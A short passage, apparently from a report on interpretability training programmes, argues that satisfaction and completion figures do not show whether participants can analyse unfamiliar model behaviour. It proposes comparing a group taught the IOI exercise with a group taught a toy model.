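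These figures show that people enjoy the programmes, mostly finish them and feel more confident afterwards, but not whether participants could analyse an unfamiliar behaviour. Instructors could test this by giving one group the IOI exercise and another a toy model for the same number of hours, then asking both to explain a behaviour that neither had seen.
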